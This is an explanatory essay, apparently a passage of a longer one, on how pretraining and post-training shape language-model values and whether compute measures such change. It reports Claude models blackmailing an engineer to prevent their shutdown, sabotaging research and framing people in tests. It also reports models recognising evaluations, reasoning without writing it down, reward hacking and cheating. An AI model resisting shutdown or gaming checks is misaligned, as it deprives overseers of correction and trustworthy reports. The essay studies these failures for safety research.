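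If the persona explanation is broadly right, it supports only part of the human-prior argument. Pretraining would supply the model's disposition, but that would include a villainous persona as well as a helpful one. Fine-tuning on about 3 million tokens was enough to bring out the villainous persona in a fifth of GPT-4o's answers. The small size of post-training may therefore be a reason to expect recognisably human values, but it is no reason to expect good ones.

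Longer post-training may also do more than select a character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would give the assistant a harmless task and tails a harmful one. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's own lines, although Marks and colleagues don't think this settles how much of the model's behaviour comes from the Assistant character.

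Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training could produce goals that do not belong to any character, as when a network learns Go by reinforcement without human examples. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to how assistants behave, even though developers greatly increased post-training during 2025.

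## Training on text about how AI behaves

If post-training brings out characters that a model learned in pretraining, the model's dispositions should depend partly on what it read about AI, from science fiction about hostile computers to research papers on deception. This affects whether pretraining compute could serve as a unit for dispositions. One could ask how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect as a given post-training change, but the answer would mean something only if a given amount of pretraining had a fairly predictable effect on dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) held compute nearly constant and varied the text about AI.

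### Nearly equal compute, different text

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. Another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text followed in "midtraining", the last part of base training. At six operations per parameter per token, each model took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

The researchers trained the baseline model on ordinary text. For a filtered model, they removed the roughly 9% of documents that seemed to discuss AI or hostile non-human minds, and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. They also trained the remaining models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. Some models received 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, about 1% of the total, spread throughout training.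 Others received about 0.5 billion tokens, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, a model designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action and their average score on seven ordinary benchmarks after post-training.

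| Text about AI | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | Post-trained, covered scenarios | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 48% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 45% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 47% |
| Aligned AI, at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 47% |
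| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 46% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 48% |
| Misaligned AI, at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 49% |

The two base models trained on synthetic documents at the end of training had the same number of parameters and training tokens, but one chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time and the other 73.5%, so compute alone cannot measure the effect of such documents. Even when only tokens about well-behaved AI are counted, their number does not determine the effect. In the base models, 0.5 billion of these tokens at the end of training had a larger effect than 5.5 billion spread throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did slightly better.

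The effect of post-training also varied between models. All of them received the same fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens of conversation, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. This lowered the misalignment rate by 28 percentage points in the model trained on text about misaligned AI at the end of its earlier training, and raised it by 18 points in the one trained on text about aligned AI in midtraining. Some of the shift may come from the prompts, because only the base models' prompts identified the model as an AI. With a similar prompt, the post-trained models still showed changes of −26 and +14 points. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to the safety examples, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

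The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout ended up less misaligned than the baseline, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But this model's misalignment had already dropped early in midtraining, while its training data still contained the same proportion of misaligned documents, and they have no clear explanation for that drop.

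Benchmark scores reflect little of this change in behavior. The baseline and the model trained on text about misaligned AI at the end of training both average 49%, so a compute-equivalent gain calculated from that average would be about 1, although the second model chose the misaligned action 11 percentage points more often. Training on text about aligned AI lowered the average by 2 to 4 points. The largest losses were in the model trained on this text throughout, which scored 11 points below the baseline on both ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The runs were too expensive to repeat with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be chance.

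There are also reasons for caution about the misalignment rates. Language models had written an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered scenario, which comes close to training on the test. The results on held-out scenarios make that less of a concern, but those scenarios have the same two-choice format. The baseline model's 45% is also close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and this model showed the strongest preference for one answer position. It may have had no settled disposition, rather than a fairly bad one that the synthetic documents corrected. Scores on the Big Five personality traits hardly changed, and training on documents about aligned AI did not stop narrow fine-tuning from making the models broadly misaligned.

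### Refusals, advice and stories

Anthropic has tried related methods on much larger models. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training data that might stop this kind of behaviour. Its main test uses three scenarios in which the model works as an agent and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

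| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get refusals with better reasons, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as "work openly within established rules". They removed these instructions before training. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only answers questions, so the examples look quite unlike the test. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without this rewrite, the advice data lowered the misalignment rate only to 19%.

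The advice reduced misalignment about 30 times as much per token as the plain refusals did. Its effect also carried over better to a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best and training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misalignment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

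Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by a small set of ordinary conversations. Fourteen million tokens of stories were enough to improve results significantly. A larger mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. When the researchers turned documents into conversations with the same content, the models learned less about the constitution.

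Tice and colleagues had found that fiction worked poorly and that their models learned much more from short, dense documents about the tested situations. They suggest that models of that size may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice. Their stories also differed from Anthropic's, many of which narrated the character's reasons and state of mind. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories matter.

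They attribute the original blackmail to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations, which left the model, when it worked as an agent, to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This supports the idea that pretraining shapes dispositions, but not the reassuring conclusion that the human-prior argument draws from it, because here the disposition learned from human text was the problem.

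The improvements survived reinforcement learning (RL) in an experiment with smaller Claude models. Models trained on the constitution documents began ahead of the baseline and stayed ahead. But the RL environments targeted harmlessness, and training in them improved the baseline too. The experiment therefore does not test whether the improvements would survive a long run of reasoning RL, or RL that rewards cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that they would.

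Very little compute can be enough for a targeted correction. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, with about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. That chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so half an hour amounts to at most

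10¹⁵ × 1,800 = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining of one of Tice and colleagues' small models. This leaves out the compute that the agents used to find the methods. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations and on larger models. Anthropic notes that the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

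Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, on its interpretability team, was less hopeful. In December 2026 he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment is compatible with these successes. Kutasov and colleagues' comparison includes 85 million tokens that produced little improvement beyond the test and 3 million that produced much more. They selected the advice data after trying many alternatives, so it shows what is possible rather than typical. Lindsey was also writing seven months later, about newer models.

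### Stances on contested questions

A different kind of study follows the opinions that a model expresses as post-training proceeds. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. For a topic T and a stance s, the drift between checkpoints t and t′ is

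drift = v(T, s) at t′ − v(T, s) at t

where v is the average probability of that stance. A drift of 0.1 therefore means 10 percentage points.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38 and got close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, neutrality rose by 0.01 and support by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way, with about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat being neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca being supportive. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions. General benchmark scores did not fall in either case.

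The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, but some of their figures show a larger one. The table gives the drift in support and neutrality after training with three algorithms on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

| Topic | PPO, support / neutral | DPO, support / neutral | SimPO, support / neutral |
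|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

Preference training with SimPO produced a drift of 0.27 on climate change, about 70% of the 0.38 that fine-tuning on WildChat produced on immigration. Fine-tuning had the largest single effect, but the effect of preference training was not negligible.

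One reason for the smaller effect is that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets tend to express the same values and differ mostly in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. With the supportive answers marked as preferred, the effect of training on the same examples depended on the algorithm. DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO's objective penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift.

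Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in commercial models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely resembled the production versions on tests of alignment dilemmas, refusals and cheating. If reinforcement learning took more compute than fine-tuning, as seems likely, then fine-tuning had more influence on the measured behaviour despite using less compute.

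The researchers warn against applying this result to other model families. One commenter suggested that Google's safety-related reinforcement learning may be ineffective, or that the tests may miss what it changes. The comparison also does not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining, since it includes no results for the base models alone. Changing the fine-tuning data is also harder than the result suggests, because Google DeepMind found in a follow-up that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the data often failed to remove the trait from the model.

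### Measuring the change directly

These studies measure changes in disposition in their own units. The simplest measure is the difference in behaviour between two checkpoints, which Bhatia and colleagues call drift. A drift of +0.18 in support means that, on balance, at least 18% of the answers moved into that category. Unlike a compute-equivalent gain, drift doesn't require a scaling curve, and its sign shows the direction of the change.

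This measure covers only the questions asked, and averages can hide changes. A model that supports half the proposals on a topic and opposes the rest could reverse every answer and still have a drift of zero. A model's stated values may also differ from the values it acts on. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude's answers about its own beliefs differed from its answers about what "Claude" believes, even in Opus 4.5.

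A model that recognises a test creates a bigger problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If later training raises the share of tests it recognises from 10% to 80%, its measured misalignment falls from 18% to 4%, even though it misbehaves just as often when it believes a situation is real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests so often that the usual alignment evaluations no longer worked until interpretability researchers found a way to suppress the recognition. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

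Researchers can avoid artificial tests by studying ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations and places each model's expressed values on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. This method suits everyday differences between models but is less suitable for rare behaviour such as blackmail, which may not occur at all in a sample of that size. Another limitation is that different models may attract different requests.

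A second measure is how far a model's outputs diverge from those of its base model. The usual formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also the basis of PPO's penalty:

D = Σ p_new(y) × ln(p_new(y) / p_base(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and p is the probability that each model gives to y. This measure needs no list of values and no judge, but it treats every difference in wording alike. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a model start every answer with "Certainly", which the base model did 1% of the time. The first word alone then contributes ln(100), or about 4.6. If fine-tuning instead raises the chance of blackmail in some scenario from 1% to 50%, the divergence for that choice is

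0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.6

So the harmless habit counts almost three times as much as the dangerous one. The result also depends on the prompts, and a change that appears only after a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the average.

Comparing the models' internal activity can reveal more about the content of a change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activity strongly enough for researchers to identify the subject. Knowing the subject isn't enough to know the model's resulting disposition, though. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile, but the same code mostly didn't have this effect when users in the training examples had asked for insecure code.

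The third option is to measure how much training it takes to reverse a change. This is the closest to a compute-equivalent, since the result is measured in examples, tokens or FLOP, and it gives some indication of how deep the change goes. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python tasks and multiple-choice questions to test whether the behavior learned in pretraining would return, as earlier work on "alignment elasticity" had predicted. The misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them.

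That training was not an attempt to change the models' values, however, and the amount of training needed for a reversal depends heavily on the data. Just 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score close to zero. Such a reversal may be superficial, since other insecure-code models that had seemed to recover still misbehaved when prompts resembled their original training. The amount of training needed can also depend on the direction of the change. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with opposing answers, DPO readily strengthened support for immigration in a model that already leaned that way, but the same number of examples in the other direction moved it only part of the way towards opposition.

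## Steven Byrnes's argument from the sources of capability

In July 2026, Steven Byrnes argued in a LessWrong post that language models still get most of their capabilities from imitative learning rather than RL. By imitative learning he means pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict text and then produces text of the same kind. He thinks this explains why current models are mostly not ruthless, and he expects more RL to make them ruthless. If he is right, a measure of how much RL adds to a model's capability is also evidence about its values.

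Byrnes considers RL's contribution large but far smaller than imitation's. He compares RL to an elephant and imitation to Mount Everest. He is mainly concerned with RL in which a program checks the result, as in reasoning RL. If a company trains a model to imitate reasoning that another model learned through RL, he counts that as RL too.

### Evidence that capability comes mostly from imitation

Byrnes's theoretical evidence concerns information. Ord worked out the numbers in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, every token of text provides something to learn from. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, this is at most about 16 bits per token, and Ord estimates about 3 bits once the model can guess much of the text. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit.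 If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is

1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 bits per token

or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million. An attempt provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 5%, the average is about 0.29 bits.

Byrnes concludes that if RL used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He adds that it would account for 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates were very different. This second claim is weaker because, in the usual algorithms, a single reward adjusts the probability of every token in the attempt, so one bit of reward can change the weights far more than one bit of pretraining does.

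His next piece of evidence is that models' written reasoning is still readable. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning, while RL usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning can become less readable. The reasoning of leading models can be odd, but it is much closer to English than to a random string of tokens, so Byrnes infers that RL has changed the models relatively little. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind starts from the premise that imitation dominates and predicts that reasoning will stay readable for some time. Either inference is reasonable, but using each to support the other would be circular.

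Companies also continue to pay experts to write examples for models to imitate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that they would not spend billions of dollars a year on this if it did not improve their best models. But he could not separate this spending from what they pay for RL tasks. The spending also shows only that imitation is valuable, not that it contributes more than RL.

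Finally, models in some experiments got similar scores without RL. Besides Yue and colleagues' finding that base models can solve many of the same problems given enough attempts, Byrnes cites a sampling algorithm that brought the scores of a model without reasoning RL close to those of its RL-trained counterpart. In another experiment, researchers randomly perturbed a model's weights, took a majority vote among the resulting models, and got comparable results. Interpretability research co-authored by Neel Nanda found that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, such as backtracking or switching strategies, which might explain why these methods work.

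Byrnes warns against relying too heavily on these experiments, which used older open models. Liu and colleagues (2025) also reported problems that an RL-trained model could solve and the base model could not, no matter how many attempts it was given. Byrnes doubts that solving them requires new methods of reasoning. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is 10⁻²⁰. Raising the success rate per step to 95% raises that chance to 36%.

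### How Byrnes gets from capabilities to motives

The link to motives comes from *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which Byrnes published in February 2026. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Random actions almost never achieve anything difficult, so there must be some explanation for a competent system's choices. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice:

- **Imitation:** The system does what a skilled human would do in the same situation.
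- **Consequentialism:** The system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.

RL produces consequentialism, which Byrnes expects to be ruthless by default because RL reinforces any means of getting a higher reward. For example, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. Imitation does not have this tendency, since most of the people who wrote the model's training text were not ruthless.

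In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes had described how the two combine. In his deliberately simplified picture, a pretrained model has some niceness that lasts, some that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and much behaviour that is incoherent or unpleasant. Training for human approval removes most of the unpleasant behaviour, but it cannot distinguish lasting niceness from the treacherous kind, so their ratio stays the same. RL for competence then increases the treacherous share.

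In the July post, Byrnes says that models are ruthless some of the time, which fits with RL supplying some but not most of their capabilities. He says that as developers add more RL, it dilutes the niceness that came from imitation.

Byrnes's argument is less reassuring than the usual human-prior argument. He points out that it is a bad sign for models with more RL if its comparatively small contribution already causes obvious problems. He also allows that humanlike behaviour can be bad. His example in *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* is Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which by his account had no RL. Sydney was jealous and spiteful, and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife.

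### Why a few bits can be worth so much compute

One commenter asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their compute on RL if it contributed so little. In response, Byrnes changed a heading in his post where he had claimed that a GPU-hour of RL contributes orders of magnitude less to capabilities than a GPU-hour of imitation. The heading now refers only to information. He explained that RL makes a small change to the model that is very valuable to companies. Imitation could produce the same change with less compute, but only if another model already had the skill.

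How companies divide compute between pretraining and RL also does not show how much each has contributed in total. Another commenter noted that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute reduces the remaining avoidable loss by only about 11%. Companies may therefore put more into RL because further pretraining has become less useful, even if past pretraining supplied most of the model's abilities.

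Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), published two days after Byrnes's post, offers an explanation for RL's success. RL can produce large gains in as few as ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. Having more information to learn from doesn't explain the difference, because fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts provides a signal for every token, yet Millidge notes that it works less well than RL.

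Millidge's explanation is that the few bits RL provides are useful because the reward depends only on whether the model succeeds at the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with completing a particular task, and can obscure the information that does. RL works only if the base model is already good enough to succeed sometimes, so developers first train it on examples of the behaviour they want to improve.

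The post sets alignment aside by assuming that the reward is perfectly specified. Without that assumption, the explanation is worrying, because if the tests in a programming environment reward cheating, the few bits from RL select specifically for cheating.

Millidge also notes that a small change in a large model's weights can change its behaviour a lot, so RL could have a large effect even if Byrnes is right that it hardly moves the weights. The same caution applies to a summary of earlier research by Ekdeep Singh, which a commenter passed on to Byrnes. According to Singh, post-training changes little in a model, and its predictions on pretraining text remain close to those of the base model. But web pages rarely present a model with a chance to deceive its developers, so comparing predictions on such text could miss a change in its tendency to deceive them.

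### How much information it takes to change a value

Another commenter objected that some bits matter much more than others. Which pastry a bakery is famous for is almost irrelevant to alignment, but goals and habits of reasoning matter a great deal and may take very little information to specify. The commenter pointed out that a complete RL training program fits into about 500 lines of Python.

Byrnes agreed about the pastry but replied that goals also come from pretraining. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, such predictions can turn into goal-directed actions. This is a good answer to the idea that pretraining supplies only facts, but it does not show how much more training it would take to change which goals the model acts on.

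A rough calculation suggests that the information limit is not much of an obstacle. In the earlier example of Bayesian updating, training raised the odds of a malicious Assistant about 21,000-fold. The information needed for that is

log₂(21,000) ≈ 14 bits

Pretraining on ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each supplies 3 × 10¹³ bits. An RL run with a million pass-or-fail attempts supplies at most a million bits, or about 0.000003% as many. A million bits is still about 70,000 times what this change in character requires. Real training uses information less efficiently, and most rewards reflect skill more than character, but RL's tiny share of the information still leaves plenty of room for a change in values.

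Readable reasoning may also hide important changes inside a model. One commenter compared models to expert chess players and mathematicians, who develop new ways of seeing a problem but still explain their conclusions in ordinary words. A model might likewise use new abstractions internally and write readable text because text is how it keeps track of its work.

Byrnes accepted that some change of this kind is possible, but argued that RL could not have completely transformed a model whose reasoning is still readable. He compared such a transformation to a teenager in her first number theory class becoming an expert many years later. The expert's notes would be incomprehensible to her younger self, even where they used words instead of symbols. AlphaZero did make a leap of that size in Go and chess through RL alone.

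That argument is reasonable for knowledge, but it has less bearing on values. A model can become deceptive without new concepts, because human text already contains all the information about lying that it needs. For example, o3-mini reasoned about a "bad boy persona" in plain English.

Nobody in the discussion could put a limit on how fast RL dilutes a model's niceness. Byrnes agreed that he could not derive one from first principles, but said there was now some empirical evidence. One way to measure the effect is to give the same RL to models that start with different dispositions. OpenAI did this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training separate models on documents about aligned AI, misaligned AI or neither before giving them all the same reasoning training. The improvements in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment survived RL, but that RL targeted harmlessness rather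 than competence.

### What percentage of a model comes from RL

Byrnes suggests measuring each stage's contribution in bits of selection, meaning how many times training doubles the probability of a good answer. *Foom & Doom 2* gives an invented example about a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
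| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reasoning RL | 30% | 4.9 |

Byrnes uses this example to support the claim that 99% of a model's competent behaviour comes from imitation, but the example's numbers give 95%. Another invented example, in the July post, has 322 bits from imitation and 10 from RL, which makes imitation's share 97%. On this view, post-training mostly favours some behaviours learned in pretraining over others, much as in Anthropic's persona selection model.

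This measure has a problem when applied to values. A model with random weights produces gibberish, so pretraining gets most of the credit for any coherent text, including a blackmail message. Suppose pretraining raises the probability of blackmail in some situation from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. Pretraining has supplied about 97% of the bits, even though RL made the model a habitual blackmailer. The share would be the same if RL had instead raised the probability of a polite refusal by the same amount.

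One could also use compute-equivalent gains to derive very different percentages for how much of a model's capability comes from RL. The table shows these percentages for a model whose pretraining took 10²⁵ FLOP.

| RL's share of | Gain of 1.5 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 33% | 90% | 99% |
| Orders of magnitude above 10²² FLOP | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| Orders of magnitude above 1 FLOP | 0.7% | 4% | 7% |

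The 90% in the first row corresponds to the earlier example in which RL added nine times as much as pretraining. But this method would also give 90% for the last tenfold increase in pretraining compute, whatever the model had learned before.

Counting orders of magnitude gives every tenfold increase the same weight, which makes sense if test scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The share then depends on the starting point:

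share = log₁₀(CEG) / log₁₀(CEG × 10²⁵ / C₀)

If base models do no better than guessing below 10²² FLOP, then 10²² is a natural choice for C₀, and RL's share is 1/4. Starting from 1 FLOP instead makes it 1/26, or about 4%. Starting from 1 FLOP is arbitrary, but so is Byrnes's choice to start from random weights if the question is which values a model has. With a gain of 1.5 and a start at 1 FLOP, pretraining's share exceeds the 99% that one participant in the discussion said would be somewhat comforting.

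Choosing a baseline does not remove all the ambiguity, because the stages affect each other. Take four models with these invented scores:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Less pretraining | 20% | 25% |
| More pretraining | 40% | 60% |

The best model scores 40 points higher than the worst. If we add the extra pretraining before RL, RL contributes 20 of those points. If we add RL first, it contributes only 5. Extra pretraining alone therefore adds 20 points and RL alone adds 5, while the other 15 require both. Shen and colleagues' chess models showed this kind of interaction, since RL improved them faster when they had more pretraining.

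In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes criticised an estimate of algorithmic progress for a similar reason. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over older networks is ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018, only because models are bigger. The estimate would count this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement, even if nobody had improved the algorithm since 2018. When a better base model makes the same RL more productive, it is equally unclear whether pretraining or RL should get the credit.

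### Why a share of capability is not a share of values

Even if everyone agreed on a percentage, it would still be a percentage of capability. *Foom & Doom 2* contains a useful way to think about the missing step. Byrnes suggests that RL may have an "exchange rate", at which developers buy competence by giving up some of the model's niceness. In a simple form,

niceness lost = capability gained through RL × niceness lost per unit of capability

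At best, a compute-equivalent gain measures the capability gained. Byrnes expects the exchange rate between capability and niceness to vary, because early RL environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix those bugs. Anthropic reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% with inoculation prompting, which would improve the exchange rate by a factor of 4 to 10. If niceness fell in proportion to the logarithm of the gain, a carefully trained model with a gain of 100 could keep more niceness than a carelessly trained one with a gain of 10.

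A small gain also doesn't prove that humanlike values survived, as the insecure-code experiment showed. The formula predicts that training that adds no capability causes no loss of niceness, so it leaves out some of the ways values can change.

A large gain also doesn't show that those values are gone. Retrieval produces a gain without changing the weights, and much of the gain from reasoning comes from longer answers. Even when RL produces the gain, it may teach a model to work harder and more skilfully towards goals that people also have. The commenter who asked for a limit on dilution thought RL might produce either a ruthless agent with a few human habits or an enthusiastic, humanlike one with some ruthless instincts. Byrnes called this view very reasonable overall.

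His later work also puts more emphasis on what developers reward. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* links each kind of training to a typical failure. Imitation passes on human vices, and training for human approval encourages flattery. Training on automatic checks leads models to satisfy the letter of a task by any means, while training on another AI's judgments rewards convincing deception. Two RL runs with the same gain could therefore lead to different problems. In the discussion, Byrnes added that a model trained to imitate the reasoning of a ruthless RL-trained model can become ruthless too, even without RL of its own.

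### Skills and motives learned together

It is still reasonable to treat a large gain as weak evidence that a model's motives have changed, because RL reinforces whatever produced a successful action, which may include both the ability to pass a test and the desire to pass it.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops this idea. A motivation gains influence during training if it leads to behaviour that the training rewards. A wish to please the developers, a wish for reward and a wish for power in the future can all lead a model to do well on the same task, so high scores do not reveal which one it has. But if a flawed test rewards cheating, a model that always follows its developers' intentions scores lower than one that cheats when it can, so harder optimisation favours the cheating motive.

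The starting probabilities also matter. Pretraining still seems to shape much of current models' behaviour, partly because many models never try certain forms of cheating and so are never rewarded for them. According to the post, imitation will probably have less influence as developers optimise behaviour harder. A large gain is therefore a reason to expect less of the original motives to remain, to the extent that it reflects harder optimisation.

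*Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model of how one such motive could spread. It divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about getting a reward and those in which it simply works on the task. The expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, s is their average reward, and l is the average reward of the other attempts. If p follows a logistic curve and training moves along the gradient, the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to

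p × (1 − p) × (s − l)

Reward-seeking therefore spreads only while it works better than ordinary skill, and it spreads slowly when it is rare. For the same difference in reward, training pushes toward it about 90 times more strongly at p = 10% than at p = 0.1%. If the model quickly learns to do the task well without thinking about reward, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it becomes common.

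Two models could have the same score, and the same compute-equivalent gain, by these different routes. Which route training takes also depends on how many environments the developers use. If a habit of thinking about reward transfers between environments better than task-specific skills do, each new environment strengthens the habit, and beyond a certain number it outweighs those skills. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments this takes. Training on many kinds of task would also tend to raise scores on many tests, so large, broad gains and reward-seeking could have a common cause.

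The toy model relies on strong assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that it describes real training runs. One assumption, for example, is that reward-seeking is a single trait, and another is that ordinary skills do not help a reward-seeking model. The post reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged naturally in practice, and proposes experiments with small language models to measure how well such habits and skills transfer.

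How much we should learn from a large gain depends on how much more common such gains are among models whose motives have changed. Suppose that RL has substantially changed the motives of 20% of models, and that 60% of these have a large gain, compared with 40% of the others. The probability that a model with a large gain has changed motives is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%

An increase from 20% to 27% is small but worth knowing about. It would be even smaller for someone who already knew which tasks the developers had used and how often cheating had been rewarded, because those facts explain most of the connection between the gain and the motives.
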